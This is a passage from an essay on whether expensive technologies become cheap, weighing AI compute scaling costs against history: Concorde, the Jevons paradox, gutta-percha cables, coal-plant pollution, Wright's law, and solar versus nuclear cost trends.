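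The $100 billion figure is less reliable than the argument behind it. Cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement. If computing rises with the ninth power of the improvement, that takes about 1,800 times the computing, which would have cost roughly $2 billion. The paper's projection of 100,000 times matches a power of about 14, which the team got from a cruder measure based on processors and running time. Another curve fitted the data about equally well and put the cost at $10 million trillion. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) reports that in 2022 the group put the extra computing at only 567 times. Thompson and his co-authors had warned that their extrapolations were imprecise, and the numbers are best read as illustrating how quickly costs climb.

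ImageNet turned out to be a poor test of the forecast. Google's CoCa model reduced the error rate to 9% in 2022. But Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong, so even a perfect system might not reach 5%.

Across AI as a whole, researchers found more efficient methods and investors also paid far more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch to transformers from an older kind of network, the LSTM, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help large models much more than small ones, so developers had to spend heavily to get the full benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that this advantage for large models may be partly a matter of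 choice, since researchers who expect ever more computing power will look for methods that exploit it.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Neil Thompson and another group (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimate that halving a language model's error takes roughly 90 times as much computing. That corresponds to a power of about 6.5, compared with 9 for ImageNet and the theoretical minimum of 4. The tasks are different, so the lower number doesn't prove that the approach has improved, and the computing needed still rises steeply.

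The value a buyer gets for that price depends on the job. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a task, and any mistake ruins the result. It has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If engineers halve the error rate, accuracy per step rises only from 99% to 99.5%, which someone with a one-step question would hardly notice. But the model can now finish a task of about 138 steps with the same odds. A company that wants to hand over a whole day's work may therefore pay a lot for an improvement that looks small on a test.

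Fogelson and colleagues say that revenue has so far grown fast enough to justify the increases in computing, but that it may not always do so. The 2020 paper was right that the best models would become extremely expensive, but it underestimated how much people would pay for them. It treated $100 billion as too much to spend on one model. Five years later, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend more than that on data centres, although for many models.

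### The case against bigger models

Varoquaux and colleagues accept that scale is sometimes useful, but argue that researchers pursue it too much, because benchmarks and reviewers reward it, and neglect methods that would do many jobs more cheaply. A one-gigabyte model performs well at outlining organs and tumours in medical images. In a study predicting seizure outcomes in people with epilepsy, a simple statistical model did as well as deep learning. For business data kept in tables, methods based on decision trees are more accurate than neural networks and much faster. The travel company Booking.com found that, past a certain point, better model performance stopped adding value to the business.

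The best reply to these examples is that most of the tasks in them have a maximum score. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any such test, cheap models eventually catch up with expensive ones as chips and methods improve. On measures without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can finish, the bigger spender can stay ahead indefinitely. The examples therefore show that a large model is wasteful for work a small one can do, but not that small models can do all the other work. A general model also saves its users from collecting data and building a separate system for each job, which can cost more than the computing.

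In a version of their paper revised in early 2025 or later, Varoquaux and colleagues accept that a query to a model of a given size was getting cheaper. They doubt this will be enough, since companies keep making models bigger and using them more. Covello gave companies similar advice in 2026, recommending small models for routine work and the most expensive ones only where a mistake would be costly.

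### Efficiency as part of intelligence

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining and measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this standard, a program that needs a million examples to learn what a child learns from three is less intelligent than the child, even if they end up equally good at the task.

Chollet's ARC test presents a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the rule that turns one into the other. At first, making models larger barely helped. OpenAI's models scored 0% in 2020 and 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, the company's o3 system, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%. With 172 times the computing, it scored 87.5%, roughly halving its error rate. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" in what AI could do (quoted in Willison, 2024).

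A harder version puts the system in a simple game with no instructions and compares the number of moves it makes with the number people need. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in March the best AI systems scored below 1%, while people could solve every game. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers.

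These results weaken the claim that neural networks can't learn new tasks efficiently, but they are less informative about cost. The test counts moves in the game but not the computing a model does between them, so a system can score well and still be expensive to run. A model that learned bookkeeping very inefficiently could also be a bargain if thousands of firms shared the expense. Chollet's may be a good definition of intelligence, but buyers have no particular reason to judge a model by it.

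In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text. The ARC-AGI-3 paper, which Chollet's foundation published before the September scores, describes highly efficient adaptation as "still well outside our reach". It also forecasts that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. He is therefore disputing the idea that scaling alone leads to general intelligence, and he could be right about that even if AI turned out to be very profitable.

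The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has attacked the approach more directly. He wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and argued in April 2024 that returns were diminishing, according to *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*. Marcus thinks AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model "pretty impressive" and said it was "extraordinarily" vindicating to see it write out a symbolic model of each game, with notes on where things were and what each control did. He still doubted that the ability was robust and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

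Supporters of neural networks can answer that the approach has produced symbols by itself if the network learned to write those notes in training. OpenAI has published too little about the system for outsiders to tell whether it did. Either way, whatever wall Marcus saw in 2022 did not prevent the progress that impressed him in 2026.

### The brain's twenty watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while one of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips can draw 700. Critics sometimes take this gap as proof that engineers are building AI the wrong way, but the energy a job takes also depends on how long it lasts. At these figures, a chip uses less energy than a person's brain if it finishes the job more than 35 times as fast. A large model runs on several chips at once, though those chips usually serve many users at the same time. No single ratio, including Kash Rangan's 10,000, can be right for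 every task.

The brain has a clearer advantage in learning. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over twenty years. Researchers have estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours, about 370 times as much. But millions of people can share one trained model, while every brain has to learn for itself.

Even at its widest, the gap is weak evidence of a flaw. The brain shows that thinking is physically possible on 20 watts, so today's machines have much room to improve. Rangan gave his figure while arguing that costs would fall. The comparison would count against the approach only if the waste came from neural networks themselves rather than from the chips that run them. The brain is hard to use as evidence for that, because it is itself a network of neurons, although artificial networks resemble it only loosely.

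### Concorde

Concorde is the clearest precedent for a technology that worked well but never became cheap enough. The Anglo-French airliner carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003.

Concorde's first problem was drag. In level flight, an aircraft needs thrust equal to its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. At cruising speed this ratio was about 17 for a Boeing 747 and about 7 for Concorde, because an aircraft flying faster than sound spends energy making shock waves. Concorde therefore needed about 2.4 times as much thrust per tonne, and it weighed about twice as much per passenger at take-off. Its shorter flight time did not offset this, since the energy needed is thrust multiplied by distance. Its engines were very efficient at high speed and recovered some of the loss, but more experience could not have removed the shock waves.

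The same shock waves reached the ground as a sonic boom. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which ruled out many of the best routes. The manufacturers built only 20 Concordes, and just 14 entered service, all with British Airways or Air France. The physics of supersonic flight made the aircraft burn a lot of fuel and also kept production too small for the manufacturers to learn how to build it cheaply. British Airways eventually made an operating profit on its fleet, but taxpayers had paid for the development.

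AI would be in Concorde's position if its costs had a floor like the one that drag imposed. The nearest candidate is the fourth-power rule of Thompson and his co-authors, which comes from statistics rather than from poor engineering. But the systems they measured used far more computing than the rule requires, so engineers had room to improve them. The rule also sets a minimum only for the number of calculations, and each calculation can keep getting cheaper. Concorde is therefore a better warning about AI's frontier cost than about its unit cost, because a fixed level of accuracy could become affordable even if the next improvement always looked extravagant.

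### What the view predicts

AI would be expensive now whether the technology is immature or its approach is flawed, so the size of today's costs can't show which is true. If the approach is flawed, the cost of doing a hard task at a fixed quality should stop falling even while developers still have money and competitors. Efficiency gains should increasingly go only to those who keep spending more. Cheaper methods should also begin to replace neural networks for some work, probably first in fields where experts already know which factors matter.

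If this view is right, customers will also at some point refuse to pay for the next improvement. Suppose halving the error takes 90 times the computing, and better chips and methods have made computing ten times cheaper by the time a company attempts it. The new model still costs nine times as much to train as the last one. The company can carry on if customers value the longer tasks the model can do at nine times as much, but not if they value them at only twice as much.

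Covello judges AI by whether the companies that use it make or save money. The J-curve implies that the firms to watch are those that have put their data in order and redesigned their work. In 2024 Covello guessed that investors' enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses had not become more apparent within 12 to 18 months. In 2026 he said there might be a problem if people were still saying it was early two years later, in mid-2028.

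## The view that costs shift to other people as the price falls

People who hold the third view say that a technology can mature just as its defenders predict and still cost society more every year. As its price falls, people use far more of it, and the pollution or depletion from each use adds up. Much of that damage is an external cost, which falls on other people and isn't included in the price. If so, unit cost is the wrong test of whether a technology has become affordable. Critics now make this argument about the minerals in smartphones and the electricity and water that AI uses, but it was first made about coal.

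### The rebound effect

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase the total amount burned. Steam engines by then needed far less coal for the same work than they had a century earlier, and many people expected this to make Britain's coal last longer. Jevons called that expectation "wholly a confusion of ideas." One of his examples was the blast furnace. If ironmasters need less coal for each ton of iron, their profits rise and investors build more furnaces. The price of iron falls, customers buy more of it, and eventually the new furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved.

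Economists call this extra use the rebound effect. When it outweighs the original saving, they call it the Jevons paradox. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. An elasticity of 1.2 means that a 1% fall in price raises use by about 1.2%. If the elasticity, *ε*, is the same at every price, *p*, then:

- use = *A* × *p*^(−*ε*)
- total spending = *p* × use = *A* × *p*^(1−*ε*)

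*A* is a constant that reflects the size of the market. Here is what happens when the price falls to a tenth of its old level:

| Elasticity | Use | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times as much | 1.6 times as much |

If the price fell because each unit now takes a tenth of the coal, the last column also gives the change in coal use. At an elasticity of 0.5, coal use falls by 68%, compared with 90% if demand had stayed the same. Coal use rises if the elasticity is above 1.

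The same arithmetic applies to pollution, because total damage is the amount of use multiplied by the damage per unit. With 16 times the use, the damage per unit has to fall by 94% to keep the total the same.

The paradox is much less likely when the resource is a small part of the price. If fuel makes up a tenth of the cost of a service and engineers halve the fuel it needs, the price falls by only 5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.2, use rises by about 6%, and total fuel use falls by 47%. *Quotes, data and comments*, a collection of passages from the book, includes Jevons's warning that a more efficient engine costs more to buy and maintain.

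Jevons was also too gloomy about the consequences of that growth. He calculated that if British coal consumption kept growing at 3.5% a year, it would reach 2.6 billion tons in 1961. He thought this was impossible and expected Britain to lose its industrial lead as coal became expensive. Consumption in 1961 was less than a tenth of that figure, partly because oil had replaced coal in many uses, and Britain had become far richer. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* quotes John Maynard Keynes's 1936 verdict that the argument was "over-strained and exaggerated".

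### The price and use of light

Artificial light has an unusually long price record, and it is the best evidence for both the optimists and their critics. Conventional price indexes tracked what people paid for candles, gas or electricity, but not how much light they got for the money. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus estimated the price of the light itself and found that those indexes had overstated the growth in its price since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

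*Seven centuries of energy services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006) reports that light in Britain cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800. Each person used 6,500 times as much of it, and the country as a whole used 25,000 times as much. Spending on light per person therefore roughly doubled (6,500 ÷ 3,000). But income per person rose 15-fold, so the share of income spent on light fell to about a seventh of its earlier level.

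Those figures would fit an elasticity of about 1.1 if only the price had changed. But richer people buy more light at any price. If use would have grown 15-fold anyway, in line with income, the lower price explains only the remaining 430-fold increase, which implies an elasticity of about 0.76. In that case, cheaper light alone would have reduced spending, and economic growth raised it again. Much of the apparent rebound in a long historical record may be the effect of people getting richer for other reasons.

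The energy that people used for lighting grew. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* reports that lighting efficiency rose nearly 1,400-fold between 1300 and 2000, and that light per person rose 37,000-fold after 1700. Even if the whole efficiency gain came after 1700, each person's lighting came to use at least 26 times as much energy as in 1700.

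Lighting is an extreme case, though. Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom* covers British energy services more broadly and concludes that efficiency saved energy over the long run, but less than one might expect. The rebound effect is real, but Jevons's stronger claim that efficiency increases total consumption holds only for some services.

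### Gutta-percha and the telegraph

The undersea telegraph became cheaper while its suppliers destroyed the forests it depended on. In 1866, a transatlantic telegram cost £1 a word, with a 20-word minimum. By 1888 it cost a shilling a word, a twentieth as much. The cables worked because manufacturers coated the copper wire in gutta-percha, a latex from trees in Southeast Asia that softens in hot water and hardens in the cold sea. The world had about 15,000 nautical miles of undersea cable in 1866 and more than 200,000 by 1900, according to the National Library Board's *Gutta percha*.

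Harvesters usually felled a tree to get the latex. Quartz's *The story of the humble latex* reports that a mature tree yielded about 300 grams and that the transatlantic cable of 1857 contained 250 tons. At that yield, that cable took more than 800,000 trees. Historian John Tully's *A Victorian Ecological Disaster* (2009) reports that the wild trees were almost extinct by the late nineteenth century. Tully puts the total at 88 million trees, while the Dutch colonial government's "moderate estimate" was 27 million for the 236,840 miles of cable it counted.

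According to Choo (2026), in *Supplying and sustaining the nervous system of the world (c.1850 to 1939)*, the most powerful official in the Sultanate of Johor declared a royal monopoly on gutta-percha in the 1840s, when Europeans wanted it mainly for household goods. He forced entire indigenous communities to leave their islands and search the mainland forests for gutta-percha trees. Local merchants profited from the trade and had a reason to exaggerate the shortage, since doing so raised their prices. Some reports of extinction may therefore have been premature.

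Colonial governments tried several remedies. The British banned exports from the Malay Peninsula in 1900 and hired former harvesters to find and register the surviving trees. This worked fairly well, and in 1901 the harvesters found trees in Melaka, where officials had thought there were none left. But the British let felling continue in Borneo. The Dutch government and Britain's largest cable maker also set up plantations, but these made no profit and didn't stop the felling. The companies offered to buy leaves and small branches so that harvesters could leave the trees standing, but those short of time cut down young trees instead.

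Polyethylene removed the cable industry's need for the trees. Chemists at the British company ICI had discovered this plastic by accident in 1933, and manufacturers could apply it with machines they already had. IEEE (2025) reports that companies laid more than 40,000 miles of polyethylene-insulated cable between 1945 and 1960. The wild trees have since recovered enough that a botanist told Quartz they were no longer particularly endangered. But the substitute came about half a century after the shortage, and nobody in 1890 could have counted on it.

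### The timber famine that never came

American railways laid their rails on wooden crossties, which rotted. In the early 1900s Howard Elliott, president of the Northern Pacific Railway, estimated in *Enormous Consumption of Timber by the Railroads* that US railways needed at least 100 million ties a year for replacements and another 20 million for new track. President Theodore Roosevelt warned that if forest destruction continued at the same rate, "a timber famine in the future is inevitable."

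The geographer Sherry Olson (1971), in *The Depletion Myth*, examined why the timber famine never came. The main remedy was to preserve the wood with creosote, an oil made from coal tar, which workers forced in under pressure to keep out fungi and insects. An untreated tie lasted about seven years, while treated ties today last 33 to 42 years on average, according to the Creosote Council's *Recycling Creosote-Treated Railroad Crossties*. If Elliott's 100 million replacements a year were for ties that lasted seven years, the railways had about 700 million ties in their tracks. With ties that lasted 35 years, they would have needed only 20 million replacements a year.

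FEE, a free-market think tank, credits supply and demand. That is broadly right here, because the railways had to buy their wood. When timber became scarce, they had to pay more for it, and a treatment that had seemed too expensive became worth buying. But the treatment also had an external cost. Creosote is toxic, and many former wood-treatment plants are now on the US government's list of the country's most polluted sites.

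### Coal smoke and infant deaths

Electricity also became much cheaper as its use grew. American households paid about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1940 and 2.5 cents in 1960, while prices in general doubled. Over roughly the same period, output rose sevenfold, mostly from coal-fired power stations whose owners did little to limit the smoke.

*Canary in a Coal Mine* (Clay, Lewis and Severnini, 2016) weighs the harm from the smoke of coal-fired power plants against the benefits of their electricity. It looks at infant deaths because babies' health responds quickly to both, and babies haven't had decades of earlier exposure that could confuse the results. The data cover 270 coal-fired plants that opened in the United States between 1938 and 1962, and more than 1,000 new generating units at existing plants.

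The researchers compared infant mortality in counties within 30 miles of a new plant, where most of the pollution landed, with counties 30 to 90 miles away. Simply comparing deaths before and after a plant opened would have been misleading, because infant mortality was falling almost everywhere. Suppose infant deaths fell from 35 to 31 per 1,000 births in the nearer counties and from 35 to 30 in the farther ones. The rate fell by one death less in the nearer counties, and the method attributes that difference to the plant. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the plant, which is reasonable because they did so in the years before construction began.

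On average, a new plant caused 0.6 additional infant deaths per 1,000 births each year in nearby counties, an increase of 2.1%. This figure already subtracts any lives that electricity saved. A second analysis that included new units at existing plants gave a similar result per megawatt of capacity. The effect was larger downwind, as expected if smoke was the cause.

The effect of new coal plants on infant deaths varied with how many homes already had electricity. Where few did in 1940, new coal capacity had no significant effect. Families there replaced kerosene lamps and coal stoves, and electric pumps brought them running water, so the gains roughly offset the harm from the smoke. Where most homes already had electricity, another plant brought the same smoke but much less benefit, and infant deaths rose. Hydroelectric dams, which supplied electricity without smoke, reduced infant deaths.

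New coal capacity was associated with fewer infant deaths before about 1950 and with more afterwards. By 1950, 94% of American homes had electricity, so few families were left to gain a first connection. A new plant could then increase deaths on balance, even if it burned no more coal than an earlier plant that had reduced them.

The study isn't a full accounting of coal power's costs and benefits, because it leaves out harm to adults, smoke that drifted beyond the nearby counties, and much of the benefit to distant factories and customers. But it does show that the owners could have avoided some of the harm cheaply. Fabric filters called baghouses were already in use by 1950. Clay and colleagues estimate that fitting them would have cost $170,000 per infant life saved, while economists estimate that Americans of the period implicitly valued a life at $1 million.

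The owners had no financial reason to fit filters, since they would have paid for them while other people's children benefited. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1963, but it mostly funded research and advice, and strict national limits came only after 1970. By 2023, power stations emitted over 90% less sulphur dioxide than in 1990 while generating more electricity. Both the law and cheap natural gas, which replaced much of the coal, contributed to this drop.

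### Why some burdens needed a law

The railways largely solved their timber problem themselves because they paid for the wood, but the power companies paid nothing to put smoke into the air, so they did not solve that problem. The smoke could have become much worse without adding a cent to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, so no change in the price of electricity would have given them a reason to stop.

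Gutta-percha is an intermediate case. Buyers paid for the latex, and scarcity raised its price. But if a harvester left a young tree standing in an open forest, somebody else could cut it down, so a higher price encouraged people to fell the remaining trees faster. Laws could help where officials were able to enforce them, as on parts of the Malay Peninsula, but only a substitute removed the demand.

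A shortage is therefore more likely to correct itself than pollution is, if someone owns the scarce resource and charges for it. Even then, the correction may just move the harm elsewhere, as creosote did.

### The reply that people use more because they gain

Defenders of cheap technology can accept the rebound effect and still reject the conclusion. People use 6,500 times as much light because they want to read, work and walk home safely after dark. When a cheaper Chinese AI model alarmed investors in January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox as good news, since cheaper AI would mean more use. On this view, critics who look only at total resource use ignore how people benefit from the technology.

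Economists measure this benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and the actual price. Visualizing Energy's *How did people benefit from energy transitions in the United Kingdom?* gives the example of someone who would have paid $25 a month for a streaming service but pays $15, and gains $10 a month.

Suppose a customer buys one unit of a service at $10. If the price falls to $1 and the elasticity of demand is 1.2, the customer buys about 16 units. Spending rises from $10 to about $16, but the formula implies that consumer surplus rises by about $29. If each unit does 50 cents of damage to the neighbours, total damage rises from 50 cents to about $8. The gain is nearly four times the added harm, so the reply succeeds as a defence of the price fall as a whole.

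It doesn't justify every unit. The sixteenth unit is worth only about $1 to the customer but costs $1.50 once the damage is included. If the price included that damage, the customer would buy about 10 units, and the neighbours would suffer about $5 of damage instead of $8. The coal plants followed this pattern. The earliest ones greatly benefited families, but that doesn't justify the later ones, which brought the same smoke to places that already had electricity.

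The reply also assumes that one person's gain can cancel another's loss. The customer's $29 doesn't help the neighbours unless somebody compensates them. The reply is strongest when the same people receive both the benefit and the harm, as when many families got electric light and coal smoke from the same new plant. It is much weaker when the harm falls on people who get little in return, like the island communities that the ruler of Johor forced to look for gutta-percha.

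## How often expensive technologies became cheap

Steam engines and integrated circuits became cheap, but Concorde did not. Estimating how often expensive technologies become cheap requires cost records for many technologies, including those that stayed expensive. Researchers have collected them for several dozen technologies, mostly to test a rule first applied to aeroplanes.

### Wright's law

In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this Wright's law, or the experience curve:

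*c*(*y*) = *c*₁ × *y*^(−*α*)

Here *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *c*(*y*) is the cost of the *y*th unit, and *α* determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of *y* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*α*), so the learning rate, the percentage saved per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−*α*). *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 20% as a typical learning rate, which corresponds to an *α* of about 0.32.

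If the first unit costs $1,000 and the learning rate is 20%, the second unit costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. After ten doublings, unit 1,024 costs $1,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or $107, about 11% of the starting cost. At a learning rate of 5%, it would cost $599.

Each doubling takes twice as many units as the one before. The first ten doublings in this example take about a thousand units, and the next ten take about a million. A technology that few people want will therefore stay expensive even if its makers learn quickly.

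*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied the manufacture of fixed designs. Analysts now apply his law to whole technologies, such as the transistor, whose makers changed the design many times. It is less obvious why the law should hold when the design changes.

### How well the law predicts

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with five other formulas, using data on 62 technologies that ranged from transistors to beer. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past year, then checked its forecasts against actual costs in later years. Wright's law did best, but only slightly better than a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of how much is produced. *How well do experience curves predict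 technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

The two laws perform so similarly because production of most of these technologies grew at a steady rate. If cumulative production doubles every three years and the cost falls by 7% a year, the cost falls by 20% with each doubling. Both laws then fit the data equally well, so the data can't show whether production or the passage of time reduced the cost.

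If production itself brings down the cost of AI equipment, somebody has to buy it while it is expensive so that it can be cheap later. If most of the improvement comes from research elsewhere, a company could save money by waiting. Nagy and his co-authors could not determine which is true, because they had too few examples of technologies whose production grew unevenly.

Their forecasts also had wide margins of error. Using data up to 2009, they predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents.

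Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such margins should grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend: each year it moves by the average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* years of changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the average squared error grows in proportion to

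*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the second from error in the estimated trend, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. With five years of data, the formula gives 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error scales with the square root of these figures, so it is about three times as large at twenty years. With 33 years of data, the twenty-year figure falls to 32.

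Farmer and Lafond checked this against more than 6,000 forecasts. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because an unusually good or bad year tended to be followed by another like it. The model fitted well once they corrected for this. Technologies that improved faster also had more erratic costs. Forecasts that extrapolate AI prices from a few years of very rapid decline are therefore likely to have large errors in either direction.

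### How many got cheap, and how fast

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies. The costs of 53 of them (80%) fell by a statistically significant amount. The researchers dropped the other 13, which included crude oil, petrol, corn, sugar and nuclear electricity, from the forecasting test.

Most of the costs fell slowly, and the typical rate was about 6% a year. Only five of the 66 technologies fell in cost by more than 12% a year: laser diodes, memory chips, transistors, hard disks and DNA sequencing. The costs of all five fell by between 30% and 57% a year. At the typical rate, a cost takes almost forty years to fall to a tenth of its starting level, compared with about five years for transistors.

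The 80% figure is also too high to use as the odds for a new technology. Most of these records come from a database by Nagy and his co-authors, who included a technology only if they could find at least ten years of unbroken data on its cost and production. A product that never found buyers leaves no such record. Suppose that companies launch 100 expensive technologies. Sixty fail within ten years and leave no usable data, and 32 of the remaining 40 get cheaper. A researcher who studied the 40 records would find a success rate of 80%, although only 32% of the 100 technologies succeeded. These numbers are invented, because nobody has counted the missing failures.

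For a technology that has already sold for ten years, 80% may be about right, since the technologies in the data had done the same. Commercial language models went on sale in 2020, so they have not yet reached that point. The data also have a bias in the other direction, understating progress because they often ignore improvements in quality. A television that costs the same as its predecessor but has a much better picture counts as no progress.

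Patent data include more of the failures, because companies patent many inventions that never sell. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) divided US patents into 1,757 technologies. Earlier research had measured how fast 30 technologies improved and found that the rate was related to how central their patents were in the network of patents citing one another. The paper used that relationship to predict the rates for all the others.

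MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports estimates that 83% of the technologies studied improve by less than 25% a year. The estimates range from 2% a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 216% for a type of online information system. Most of the technologies that improve faster than the rate Moore's law implies for chips depend on software and algorithms.

That is encouraging for AI, but these are predictions of performance rather than records of cost. The 30 measured technologies account for less than 15% of US patents, and researchers have rarely measured long-term improvement in software. The method also predicts some improvement for every technology, so it can't identify the ones that will become more expensive. Like the cost records, its predictions show most technologies improving slowly.

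### Solar panels

Solar panels were expensive when they reached the market in the 1950s. Farmer and Lafond report a price of $256 per watt of capacity in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price had fallen to 82 cents, a drop by a factor of more than 2,300. In 2013 dollars, a 300-watt panel would have cost $573,000 in 1956 and about $250 in 2013.

Solar cells found an early practical use in 1958 on the satellite Vanguard I, where the alternatives were worse. Like the first buyers of integrated circuits, satellite builders had a need that justified almost any price. Much later, Germany and Spain subsidised solar power heavily, which let manufacturers expand. The cost fell overall, though it rose for several years in the 2000s when materials became more expensive. IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020) reports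 that a solar project in Portugal won an auction in August 2020 with a record low price of 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear power did not keep getting cheaper. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) found that costs in the seven countries studied fell quickly at first, then began to rise quickly in the late 1960s and 1970s. For several decades, expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

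*The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012) estimates that each new series of French reactors cost more than the last, even after adjusting for inflation. France should have been the best place for reactors to get cheaper, because it built 58 of them and a single state-owned company ran the programme and ordered standard designs in bulk. The paper calls the programme the most successful expansion of a complex technology in the recent history of industrialised countries.

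| Reactor series | Number built | Period of construction | Average time to build (months) | Cost per kilowatt (thousands of 1998 francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 1971–1979 | 63 | 4.9 |
| CP1 | 18 | 1974–1985 | 65 | 5.5 |
| CP2 | 10 | 1976–1987 | 67 | 6.5 |
| P4 | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 | 6.9 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 | 8.4 |
| N4 | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 | 11.0–13.3 |

Going from one reactor to 58 takes almost six doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, the last French reactor would have cost about 27% as much as the first. Instead, the cost more than doubled. Grubler (2010) called this "negative learning" in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*.

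Grubler mainly blames design changes for the rise in construction costs. The first reactors followed a proven American model. France then made them larger, replaced American components with French ones, and finally introduced its own design, the N4, which had little in common with what builders already knew. The power company pushed for more output per reactor, manufacturers for more French parts, and the state research agency for technological leadership. Grubler thinks safety improvements had little effect on the cost. The reactors were cheap to run, so the electricity remained fairly cheap even as construction costs rose.

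He had to infer the cost of each reactor from yearly spending and construction schedules. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque later used figures from France's national auditor in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*. They conclude that earlier studies had exaggerated the increase in costs, and that builders did learn when they repeated a reactor of the same size and type. The later, larger reactors were still more expensive. Builders can get better at each design but still pay more overall if the designs keep changing.

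### The dispute over nuclear costs

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Ted Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built. It reports that costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries and periods. It concludes that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend associated with nuclear technology."

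*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2017) accuses the original paper of selecting data and hiding the real cost. It objects to the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant had been built in a single night. If the company spends evenly throughout construction and borrows at 7%, interest adds about 19% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and 43% to one that takes ten. Overnight costs therefore leave out much of the cost of delays, which grew longer in France with almost every series of reactors.

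The reply also objects to including early experimental and demonstration reactors. These were often small and expensive per kilowatt, which can make the next generation look like an improvement. The objection is fair when estimating the cost of a commercial reactor, but prototypes belong in the record if the question is whether technologies get cheaper after an expensive start.

In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, defenders of nuclear power call it an "extraordinary claim" that people get worse at building reactors the more they build. Grubler's account of France suggests that costs rose there because the builders were not repeating the same job. The two camps disagree about whether rising costs are inherent in nuclear power, but neither has found a fall in costs anything like solar's.

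*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that later US nuclear plants built to a given design cost more than the first, contrary to Wright's law. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. The paper concludes that the designs were poorly suited to the conditions of each site and period, and recommends using less material and automating more of the construction.

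### What separates the two groups

McNerney and colleagues propose a mathematical explanation for why some technologies improve faster than others. In their model, a technology is a set of components, and changing one also changes the cost of some others. An engineer picks a component at random, tries a new version, and keeps the change only if it lowers the combined cost of all the components it affects.

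Suppose new versions of a component have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the current version costs 0.1. If the component affects nothing else, one attempt in ten will lower its cost. If changing it also changes two other components that cost 0.1 each, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3 for an attempt to lower the total cost. The chance of that is 0.3³ ÷ 6, or about one in 220.

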